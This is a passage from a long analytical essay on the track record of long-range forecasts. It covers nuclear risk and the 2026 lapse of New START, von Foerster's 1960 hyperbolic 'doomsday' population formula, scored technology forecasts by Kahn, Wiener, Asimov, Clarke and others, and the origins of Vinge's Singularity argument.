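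A false alarm that someone catches is evidence both that the system produces false alarms and that people catch them, so the close calls do not settle the argument. Still, the accounts of 1962 make it hard to believe that the risk that year was as low as 0.1%. An average of about 1% a year seems compatible with everything that happened. If that is right, Franck and colleagues may have judged the danger reasonably well, even though the less likely outcome occurred.

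### Arms control in 2026

The record is also a poor guide if the conditions behind it change, and some have. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the expiry left the two largest arsenals without binding caps for the first time in more than half a century. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

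Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, which refused. Russia wants any wider treaty to cover Britain and France as well. The Los Angeles Times reports that China's arsenal has grown from 200 warheads to over 600 since 2020. The United States and Russia have roughly 4,000 each, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), and experts project that China will have about 1,000 by 2030.

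No country has become a nuclear power since North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, saying they wanted to stop Iran from becoming one.

The end of the caps may matter less than it sounds, since there were none in the 27 years before 1972 either, and no nuclear war broke out. But the Cuban missile crisis happened in those years. Rivalry among three countries with large arsenals may also be harder to keep stable than rivalry between two, because a force big enough to deter both rivals together looks threatening to each of them alone.

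In late September the Kremlin was still complaining that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had made the same declaration in 1985, and two years later they signed the first treaty to reduce their nuclear arsenals.

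## The 1960 formula that put infinite population in November 2026

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" appeared in *Science* in November 1960. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, wrote it with two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population estimates, and the curve reached infinity on the date in the title. The world's population kept up with the curve for about thirty years.

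### Why more people might mean faster growth

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they have to compete for food, and then their numbers level off. Von Foerster and his students thought people were different because they can communicate and form coalitions, so that the whole species begins to resemble a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition can build more canals and find more medicines, so its members live better and their numbers grow faster.

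To put this into mathematics, let *N* be the population and *a* its growth rate, meaning births minus deaths per person per year. Then d*N*/d*t* = *aN*. If *a* is constant, growth is exponential. The three authors let it rise with numbers:

*a* = *a*₀*N*^(1/*k*), and therefore d*N*/d*t* = *a*₀*N*^(1 + 1/*k*)

where *a*₀ and *k* are constants to find from the data. Moving every *N* to one side and integrating gives

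*kN*^(−1/*k*) = *a*₀(*t*₀ − *t*)

where *t*₀ is the constant of integration. The left side shrinks as the population grows, and it reaches zero, which means an infinite population, when *t* = *t*₀. Solving for *N* gives the formula:

*N* = *K* / (*t*₀ − *t*)^*k*, with *K* = (*k*/*a*₀)^*k*

If *k* is 1, this is the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth. The growth rate at any date is *k* divided by the number of years left until *t*₀. When *k* is close to 1, the population takes about half the remaining time to double.

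The authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found that the best-fitting constants were *K* = 1.79 × 10¹¹, *k* = 0.990 and *t*₀ = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The typical error was about 7%. They claimed that Charlemagne could have used their method to predict doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

A margin of 5.5 years is too wide to pick out a day. The decimal .87 does fall in mid-November, but 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) calls the choice of day a joke. Von Foerster and his coauthors also ran the formula backwards for fun and found that a solitary Adam would have lived 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

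### The formula against the count

| Year | Formula, 1 January (billions) | United Nations estimate, mid-year (billions) | Yearly growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 2.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 14% |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 | 114% |

The mathematician James Serrin checked the forecast in *Science* in 1975, and the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby checked it again in 1987 in "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which he lists in *Papers on World Population*. Population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday, according to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (2010). The economist Javier Birchenall looked back at the article in *Science* in October 2026. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians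 Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes his judgement that the hyperbola consistently did better than conventional projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s.

The formula was more accurate than some United Nations projections. In 1951 the United Nations expected at most 3.6 billion people in 1980. The formula gives 4.0 billion for that year, and the actual population was 4.4 billion. But the United Nations' 1958 projection of about 6.3 billion for 2000 was much closer than the formula's 6.9 billion.

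Writers disagree about when the formula failed. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) says a growing gap was evident from the late 1970s, while most accounts give about 1993. Both can be right. In the 1960s the population grew faster than the formula required, so it rose above the predicted level. Growth was slower than required from the mid-1970s, but the population stayed above the prediction until the mid-1990s.

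Others have tried to keep the curve by moving the date. *Hominid evolution* (2010) put infinite population at about 2040 and reported no clear deviation from the curve yet. But that version gives about 8 billion people for 2010, a billion too many. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a doomsday in 2100, with *k* at 1.17, also fits the past data reasonably well. The data therefore never fixed the date as tightly as "give or take 5.5 years" suggests. That margin allows for scatter in the estimates, but it is valid only if the formula is correct and stays correct.

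The formula gives about 60 trillion people on 12 November 2026, with two square metres of land each, and an infinite number the next day. The actual population that day was about 8.3 billion. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) reports that researchers marked the day with a "Doomsday Conference" in a Vienna palace.

### How seriously von Foerster meant it

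Von Foerster did not expect infinitely many people. Time (1960) reported within weeks that he was using the equation to get attention for a real danger, which was that any population growing at an accelerating rate is heading for trouble. The article itself has a condition under its title, which is that growth continues as it had for the previous two thousand years. It ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a kind of thermostat for population, that would cut the birth rate by about half. The authors mentioned taxing families with more than two children. (Von Foerster had three.)

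He was more serious about food. He and his co-authors thought technology had always kept up with population growth and would do so for at least three more generations. In their best-known line, they wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". The prediction about starvation has held up well so far. The world's food supply rose from about 2,200 calories per person per day in 1961 to more than 2,900 in recent years, although famines still happen.

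*Science* printed letters from mathematicians and demographers who called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). The replies appeared under all three authors' names and defended the mathematics as if in earnest. The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, found from von Foerster's papers that von Foerster wrote the replies alone. Von Foerster had trained as a magician, and he never publicly revealed the trick. He sent *Science* a withering answer to one letter, learned at the last minute that the letter was a joke, and had to rewrite his reply.

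One objection was that a population cannot double in less than nine months, the length of a pregnancy. This is true, but the formula did not require such fast doubling until mid-2025. In *Future Of The Human Race* (1961), a New Zealand newspaper article, the physicist Keay noticed a more important delay that the formula ignores, which is the fifteen or twenty years a newborn takes to become a parent. Keay thought this delay would postpone doomsday only slightly.

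Harold Dorn, an American statistician, dismissed the article in *Science* in 1962. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) quotes his prediction that it would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". Demonstrating its unreliability took about thirty years, so he was badly wrong about the timing.

The forecast could hardly have been false, because it was only about where the curve would lead if growth kept following it. Growth left the curve, so von Foerster could claim that nobody has refuted the forecast, but this is a weak defence. The claim that a larger population makes growth faster is the one worth testing, and it roughly held for a few centuries up to the 1960s.

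### Why growth slowed

World population growth peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen as saying that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". Growth has since fallen below 1% a year. If it had stayed at its peak rate, there would now be about 13 billion people.

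Part of the explanation is that the acceleration came from falling death rates. Dean Spears, an economic demographer, told Popular Science that people were not having many more children than before. Sanitation, better food and an understanding of germs kept more of those children alive. This gain can happen only once. If a fifth of children die young and doctors save all of them, the number who grow up rises by a quarter, and then no early deaths are left to prevent.

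The world's population can't grow faster than its birth rate, and the authors could have calculated that limit in 1960. The birth rate was then about 35 per thousand people a year, so the population would have grown by 3.5% a year if nobody had died at all. The formula requires faster growth than that from the late 1990s on, so people would have needed larger and larger families to keep up with it. In Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the demographer Dalkhat Ediev similarly says that the biological limits of fertility meant nobody could ever have expected the formula to work as a real forecast.

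Falling death rates explain why the acceleration had to end, and falling births explain why growth then slowed so much. The average woman had about five children in the early 1960s and has about 2.3 now, and the birth rate is a little under half what it was. ČT24's *V pátek skončí svět, spočítali v 60. letech vědci v Science* (2026) lists the five explanations that researchers give most often: couples planned their families, women stayed longer in education, contraception became easier to get, more families lived in cities, and more children survived. City families have less reason to have many children because they mostly have to pay for them, whereas farming families can put them to work.

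It is hard to say how much each of these mattered, because they tended to happen together. Governments also acted, sometimes brutally. India forcibly sterilised people between 1975 and 1977, and China introduced its one-child policy in 1979. Spears thinks birth rates would probably have fallen without coercion, as they did in Brazil, where women went from about six children each in 1960 to fewer than two without any such policy. That makes it harder to defend von Foerster as I defended Molina and Rowland over CFCs, by saying that people heeded the warning. Ediev observes that most people, when asked, want about two children, so the thermostat von Foerster asked for seems to have existed already.

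MacEachern suggests that von Foerster may have hoped for something like this. In 1960, a pregnant woman in Nova Scotia wrote to him about women who had no safe way to avoid unwanted pregnancies, and asked him to help change the law. He replied that he agreed wholeheartedly, and he kept the letters until he died, though his article never mentions what women wanted.

Von Foerster had many examples of countries where people grew richer and had fewer children, whereas Malthus had hardly any. French families had been small for over a century, and most of Europe had followed. The post-war baby boom may have made this evidence look out of date. John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, read it better. In *The Numbers Game*, a chapter of a 1972 book, he predicted that social forces would check the fastest-growing populations within a few decades.

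Birchenall thinks the mistake was to treat a passing phase as a universal law. According to Nautilus, he points out that someone in 200 BCE who extended the trend since the start of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000. He thinks people who now fear that low birth rates will cause humanity to die out are making the same mistake, since they assume that birth rates will stay low for centuries.

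Projections of the peak differ widely. The best known is the United Nations' figure of 10.3 billion in the 2080s. In 2020 researchers at the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation projected a peak of 9.7 billion in 2064, because they expected women's education and contraception to lower birth rates further. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth* puts the peak at about 2030, when its own hyperbola would otherwise reach infinity. That seems very unlikely, because births still exceed deaths by about 70 million a year. The demographer Peter McDonald thinks fertility is hard to predict more than about ten years ahead, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). If so, the real uncertainty may be larger than even the difference between the first two projections.

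### Famine and collapse

The biologist Paul Ehrlich made a much darker forecast in *The Population Bomb* (1968). He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and 1980s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Famines in Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ethiopia and elsewhere killed millions of people in those decades, but not hundreds of millions. New varieties of wheat and rice had greatly increased harvests. The forecast can't be defended by saying that people heeded the warning, because Ehrlich had said that nothing they did would be enough.

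*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and colleagues, is harder to score. They built a computer model in which population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources affect one another, and ran it under different assumptions. In the standard run, resources become so expensive to extract that industry declines, and population falls later in the twenty-first century. In 2021 the analyst Gaya Herrington compared several runs with real data. The two that fitted best were one in which pollution causes a collapse and one in which new technology prevents the worst of it. The runs are similar up to about 2020, so it was not yet possible to tell from the data which was more accurate. In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model to recent data and still got a collapse, with somewhat later peaks. This adds little, because they kept the model structure that produces the collapse.

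### The same curve in economics

Von Foerster's mechanism, coalitions, was vague. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave a clearer one in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. He assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something and that everyone else can copy it. Twice as many people then make twice as many inventions, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the population. He also assumed, like Malthus, that when better technology lets the land feed more people, the population grows instead of getting richer. Together, these assumptions make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, which is von Foerster's equation with *k* equal to 1.

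Kremer tested this on estimates going back a million years and found that growth had generally been faster when there were more people. He also used a natural experiment from about 12,000 years ago, when the ice sheets melted and the rising sea cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island from Eurasia and Africa. If people are the source of ideas, the places with the most people should have advanced furthest. By 1500 there were about 4.9 people per square kilometre in Eurasia and Africa, 0.4 in the Americas and 0.03 in Australia. Tasmania had the simplest technology of the places still inhabited, and the population of Flinders Island had died out. This order matches Kremer's prediction, but there are only five cases, and Eurasia also had better plants and animals to domesticate.

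Hanson describes this history as a series of growth modes, each with its own doubling time, rather than as a hyperbola. In the 2000 version of his paper on growth modes, he considered what another jump like those from hunting to farming and from farming to industry would do. Output doubled over 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and nearly 60 times as fast under industry as under farming. A jump of either size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and about three months. Each era had also grown the economy by a factor of a few hundred before the next one took over, which would put the next jump within about a century. Hanson says the evidence suggests this only weakly. He has only two earlier jumps to go on, and they were of very different sizes.

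Roodman's model keeps the hyperbola but adds random shocks to output, so it gives a range of possible histories. When he ran it forward many times, output reached infinity in nearly all the runs, and the median date was 2047, two years after Ray Kurzweil's date for the Singularity.

Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite in 2047. He thinks the infinity shows that the model leaves something out, such as the natural resources that production uses up. When he added resource depletion to the model, output could collapse as well as explode. He concluded that steady growth, which people in rich countries have come to expect, may be less stable than it looks. This claim is much more modest than a predicted date, but also much harder to test.

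### Ancient guesses and missing children

Critics object that nobody knows what world output was in 5000 BCE. Researchers mostly estimate it by guessing the population and assuming that people lived near subsistence. The population figures are uncertain too. Von Foerster thought his formula fitted the data, but it gives about 95 million people for the year 1, while Bostrom's figure is about 200 million. The 7% error measured how far the formula was from other people's guesses about population.

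Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the case for steady acceleration before the Industrial Revolution relies heavily on such guesses. Without them, history might show slow growth followed by one large jump. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko found that population grew exponentially at first, then somewhat faster, and became hyperbolic only around 1700. This result supports Garfinkel, though Yakovenko thinks von Foerster was right about the later period.

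I think the population estimates are good enough to establish that growth sped up enormously. Even if the estimate for the year 1 is wrong by a factor of two, average growth between the start of farming and that date was still well below 0.1% a year, compared with 2% in the 1960s. Someone who accepts the hyperbola can therefore reply that the errors are too small to matter, but a forecast of infinite population in 2047 also assumes that growth sped up smoothly, and I don't think this comparison establishes that.

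The second objection is that Kremer's feedback mechanism requires extra output to become extra people, but since the 1960s richer countries have generally had fewer children. Kremer knew this and extended his model so that population growth falls once incomes are high enough, and the extended model no longer leads to infinite population. In *1960*, Alexander (2019) argues that slower population growth in effect cancelled the singularity in 1960. The economist Charles Jones showed in 2022 that if population shrinks and new ideas come only from people, living standards can eventually stop rising.

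One reply is that the feedback could run through something other than births. A richer country can train more scientists without having more children, though only until it runs out of people to train. Alexander suggests that artificial intelligence might restore the feedback by turning money directly into researchers. Ediev thinks the formula may have captured a real feedback between population and knowledge, even though that feedback could not keep growth accelerating forever. Birchenall is more cautious, and told readers of *Science* that rapid progress in AI may be real and important without making growth accelerate forever.

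So far, world output has not accelerated as Roodman's curve requires. Its growth has slowed from about 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% a year recently.

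## One hundred innovations forecast in 1967, and other scored records

People tend to remember a forecast because it was strikingly right or wrong, so famous cases like Haldane's and von Foerster's are a poor guide to how accurate forecasts usually are. A long list of forecasts that someone else scored later is a better guide. Researchers have scored several such lists and counted between 3% and 76% of the forecasts as correct, depending on the list.

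### Kahn and Wiener's list

Herman Kahn worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, the US Air Force's research organisation, before he co-founded the Hudson Institute and began studying the long-term future. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*. The book is mostly scenarios, but it also lists a hundred innovations that they thought very likely to arrive before 2000.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight people from a range of scientific fields score the list. Each judge independently rated every forecast from 1 to 5, as Muehlhauser (2016) explains in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, a 3 meant that it had not happened yet but might, and a 5 meant "What were they thinking?" Forecasts with an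 average rating of 2 or lower counted as accurate, and about 45% met that standard.

This rule can give odd results. If five of the eight judges think an innovation has arrived and give it a 2, but the other three give it a 3, it fails with an average of about 2.4. If four judges give it a 1 and four give it a 3, it passes, although half the panel thinks it hasn't happened. Muehlhauser doubts that averaging the ratings changed the overall result much.

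The forecast of satellite television clearly came true. In 1967 satellites already relayed programmes between continents, but the signals were so weak that broadcasters needed enormous dishes to receive them. Kahn and Wiener predicted "direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers", and by the 1990s millions of families had a small dish on the roof or wall. The wording leaves little room for argument, and the judges largely agreed about the outcome.

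Human hibernation appears on the list twice, once for hours or days and once for months or years, and both versions were among the four worst-rated forecasts. Another of the four, the use of nuclear explosives for digging and mining, failed even though engineers already knew it could be done. In 1962, American engineers had blasted a crater about 100 metres deep in the Nevada desert. But the explosion spread fallout across several states, and the American programme ended in the 1970s. The Soviet Union continued until 1988, and no country digs this way now.

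Kahn and Wiener also predicted "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills". This was almost certain to come true if new exercise classes count, since someone invents one nearly every year, but it failed if they meant something like a drug that replaces exercise. It was one of the forecasts the judges disagreed on most.

Albright grouped the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those in computing and communications were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. He recommends looking for sustained trends in the underlying technology, especially falling costs. Cheaper components let more people experiment, and their inventions lower the cost again.

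This advice is reasonable, but it would have been harder to follow in 1967 than it sounds. Airliner speeds had roughly tripled since the 1930s, so they also seemed to be on a sustained trend. Apart from Concorde and its Soviet rival, airliners have hardly become faster since.

### How sure Kahn and Wiener were

Kahn and Wiener wrote that, for each innovation, some responsible people saw "a great likelihood" of it before 2000, and that the two of them would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser considers two readings. Kahn and Wiener may have expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive, or they may have meant that 90 to 95 of them each had a good chance of arriving, perhaps as low as 65%.

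He prefers the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between one to five and five to one, or probabilities between 17% and 83%, so anything on the main list should have had a chance above 83%. This inference may put too much weight on a casual phrase, since they could have meant only that the second list was less likely on average.

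They were overconfident on either reading. If they gave each innovation a 90% chance and 45% of them arrived, their average Brier score would be about 0.45. If 65% arrived, it would be about 0.29. Someone who knew nothing and gave every innovation a 50% chance would have done better, scoring 0.25.

Kahn and Wiener called the innovations on their list "very likely", so the list is a set of forecasts, even though they denied trying to "predict" any particular aspect of the future. Their denial is a good defence of their scenarios, because, as they warned, the most likely of a thousand scenarios could still have a chance of less than one in a hundred.

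It is harder to say whether 45% is a good result, because nobody polled engineers about the same hundred innovations in 1967. If most engineers already expected satellite television, Kahn and Wiener deserve little credit for predicting it.

### Why old forecasts teach so little

Muehlhauser looked for better evidence in his 2019 review of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He found a few collections that others had scored, and he paid the researchers behind one of them for a follow-up study of long-range forecasts. He still concluded that he could learn little from any of them.

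Vague wording was one reason. A forecast from 1964 expected a central data storage facility with "wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. If this describes the internet, the decade in which it came true depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Some forecasters were more precise. One wrote in 1972 that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The true figure was about 370, and the gas reached 380 around 2005, so the error is easy to measure.

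Even a precise forecast can be hard to check if nobody kept the right figures. In 1980 someone predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. Researchers checking this found two sources, but neither had a figure for 2000, so they had to estimate it from other years. They also had to decide what counts as a city.

Most of the forecasts also lacked probabilities and a baseline. A simple baseline would be enough, such as extending the recent trend in a straight line or polling educated people. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known studies went back to check them, so the forecasters had little reason to worry about being wrong.

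### Is the record fine or poor?

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, took a simpler approach by asking a research firm, Arb, to score predictions about technology by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics had replied that people are bad at predicting such things. The three writers had made many predictions, but they were famous for their science fiction rather than for being right.

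Arb's researchers collected about a third of the three men's non-fiction and ignored their stories. They marked each prediction as right, wrong, or ambiguous or a near miss. Most had no clear date, so the researchers usually gave them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, gives these results for predictions at least thirty years ahead:

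| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out the ambiguous and near misses | Share right, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

The last column follows from Karnofsky's numbers but is not his own. He was most impressed by Asimov, who wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, though a manned expedition would be in the works. Asimov also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Heinlein did much worse, getting only one of his 17 difficult predictions right. He predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that they would have conquered it. In *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, Leech (2022) concluded that the three "weren’t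 great, but weren’t terrible either".

The programmer Dan Luu disagreed. According to Linch's (2022) link post *Dan Luu*, he argued that the record of futurists is quite bad, and that this counts against present-day attempts at long-range prediction too. Luu took his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored their predictions as written, counting near misses as wrong. He excluded predictions that were too vague or claimed only that something "may" happen. Patrick Dixon, who wrote *Futurewise* (1998), had the best score, at 10%. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%, and several others got none right among the few predictions that Luu could check.

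How near misses are scored explains only a little of this difference. Counting all the ambiguous predictions and near misses as wrong would lower the three novelists' scores by three to nine percentage points, and Luu accepts that they would still be well ahead of his futurists. He also thinks Arb's scorers were too generous about what counts as a prediction. For example, they marked as right a passage that only asked whether computers would make professional sport too predictable to enjoy. He would have excluded many such passages, but did not work out what the scores would be without them.

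The choice of forecasters probably explains much of the rest. Many of Clarke's correct predictions were cautious ones about space travel, such as that unmanned probes would visit the planets first. Futurists often become well known by promising enormous changes. Nobody has scored both groups by the same rules, so we can't say exactly how much each difference matters. But the rules clearly can matter a great deal, since scores for the inventor Ray Kurzweil range from Luu's 7% to the 86% Kurzweil claims for himself.

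Karnofsky thinks these records show that people who make interesting predictions often get 40 to 50% of them right, but look foolish because they sounded so certain. He also mentions two reviews with overall accuracy rates of 76% and 37%, which are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the forecasts were. He seems to be right that the record is not hopeless. Most detailed statements anyone could make about life fifty years ahead would be false, so getting nearly half of them right takes some skill. But a planner who read Asimov's predictions in 1964 could not have known which ones would come true.

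Luu thinks the good forecasters are those who know their subject in depth and study their own mistakes. His examples include the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his 2004 predictions right, and Microsoft executives who wrote about the internet in the 1990s. But Luu chose these examples because he remembered them doing well, so they are weak evidence for his explanation. Wise's *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened and found no relation between accuracy and expertise in the field being predicted. General technical expertise helped only slightly, if at all. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on their way to coming true.

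Scoring by hand is slow; Arb's project took about eight weeks of one person's work. In early 2025, Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* tested whether a language model could do part of this work. Spicer gave OpenAI's models a newspaper article by Asimov in which Arb had found 14 predictions. In a typical run, the model found ten of them and gave seven of those ten the same score as Arb had. Spicer had adjusted his instructions to bring the scores closer to Arb's, so this agreement is weaker evidence that the method works. The number of predictions found also varied between runs, from 12 to 17 with the steadier of two models and from 6 to 17 with the other. If the method becomes reliable, someone could score Luu's futurists and Arb's novelists by the same rules with much less work.

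### Forecasts twenty-five years ahead

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided many of these problems by asking the questions himself. From the 1980s he had experts give probabilities for a fixed set of outcomes by set dates, so he could compare their forecasts with random guessing. When he published the main results in 2005, few of the ten-year forecasts had come due, and his "long-term" forecasts were mostly for three to five years. He later wrote that accuracy fell toward chance for forecasts five years ahead. Muehlhauser checked the scores and found a smaller fall than this claim had led him to expect.

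Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues analysed much longer-range forecasts in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024). In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the probability of certain changes within 5, 10 and 25 years. The questions concerned things that rarely change, such as which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders lie. The researchers chose these to give long-range forecasting a fair chance, because events that depend on next month's news are hopeless to predict 25 years ahead.

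Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to borders. On subjects where specialists had no advantage in shorter-range forecasts, accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead. One likely explanation is that a country needs years to build the reactors or enrichment plants for a bomb, and specialists can watch the work. Borders can change suddenly when a government collapses, as the Soviet Union's did three years after the first round of forecasts.

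Forecasters can easily score well when changes are rare by predicting no change. Only Pakistan and North Korea tested their first nuclear weapons between 1988 and 2022. Someone who ruled out a first test everywhere would have been right about more than 180 countries but missed both tests. Comparing specialists with generalists is therefore more informative than looking at the accuracy of either group alone.

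Together with Wise's result, this suggests that expertise helps with only some questions. It seems most useful when a change is already under way and takes a long time to complete.

### After the device arrives

These records mostly test predictions of the early steps between a capability and its lasting consequences. For example, Kahn and Wiener got one of their best ratings for "pervasive business use of computers", which the judges could give without considering how computers had affected clerks' jobs or wages.

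Arb's data allow a limited test of how well people predict the consequences of technology. The researchers separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Karnofsky gives figures for the first kind and for the total, so the figures for the second kind are calculated here by subtraction. All of these figures exclude ambiguous predictions and near misses.

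| | Right about what technology could do | Right about technology and the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three did worse on predictions that involved people. Some of these numbers are small, and the predictions about society may have been more ambitious. But in Wise's much older sample, Americans also predicted the effects of technology significantly less accurately than the technology itself.

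Dixon's forecast about telephones shows how this can happen. In 1998 he correctly expected telephone lines to keep getting cheaper, and concluded that by 2005 people would have a huge number of lines at home. They bought mobile phones instead, and many later gave up the one line they had.

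## The Singularity as a limit to prediction

Forecasters like Kahn and Dixon assumed that people would keep inventing the devices and deciding how to use them. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought this would soon stop being true. He expected people to create minds more intelligent than their own within a few decades, and argued that nobody could foresee much of what would follow. He called this change the Singularity.

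### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" goes back to John von Neumann, if his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, remembered correctly. In 1958, the year after von Neumann died, Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could no longer live as they had. Vinge (1993) quotes this passage in *Technological Singularity* and comments that von Neumann was apparently thinking of normal progress, not superhuman minds. Vinge is probably right, since von Neumann's 1955 essay in *Fortune* dealt with bombs, cheap energy and control of the weather, and described computers as helping to run industry.

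In mathematics, a function can behave very differently near an "essential singularity" depending on the direction of approach. For example, e^(1/*x*) grows without limit as *x* falls towards zero from above, but shrinks towards zero as *x* rises towards zero from below. The population formula of 1960 has a simpler kind of singularity, where the curve climbs to infinity. Ulam may have used "essential singularity" loosely, but the technical meaning would suit a future that could turn out either very well or very badly.

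In 1965 I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing, gave a reason why progress might speed up suddenly. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

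Vinge argued in January 1983 that the intelligence explosion would make the future unpredictable, a claim Good had not made. In a short article for the magazine *Omni*, he compared the arrival of superhuman intelligence to the centre of a black hole. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists the article as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". Ten years later he set out the idea at length for a NASA symposium. By then he held that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he expected ordinary progress to produce a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb.

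### Vinge's argument

The reasoning in the 1993 essay runs roughly as follows:

1. People will probably create greater-than-human intelligence. They might do it with computers, with large networks, by linking people closely to machines, or by improving the brain biologically. The first three depend on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades.
2. More intelligent minds will make faster progress. Animals mostly adapt at the speed of natural selection, but people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran these trials at higher speeds would have a similar advantage over people.
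3. These minds can create still more intelligent minds, in less time. This is Good's argument.
4. Changes that people had expected in a million years, if ever, could therefore come within a century, and perhaps very suddenly.
5. The new minds will differ from people as much as people differ from other animals, so people will understand little of what they do.
6. Models of human affairs assume that people are the most intelligent beings around. Once this is false, "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

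Steps 2 to 4 are about speed, which does not by itself make the future unknowable. A forecaster who knew where technology was heading would expect it to get there sooner. Only the fifth step puts events beyond human understanding, and Vinge supports it mainly by comparison with animals. He admits that for the period after the Singularity he has "only analogies to point to". His other evidence is that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate carefully. The writers' difficulty is weak evidence about the world, because a novelist needs characters and a plot, and a future too strange for a good novel could still be roughly forecast.

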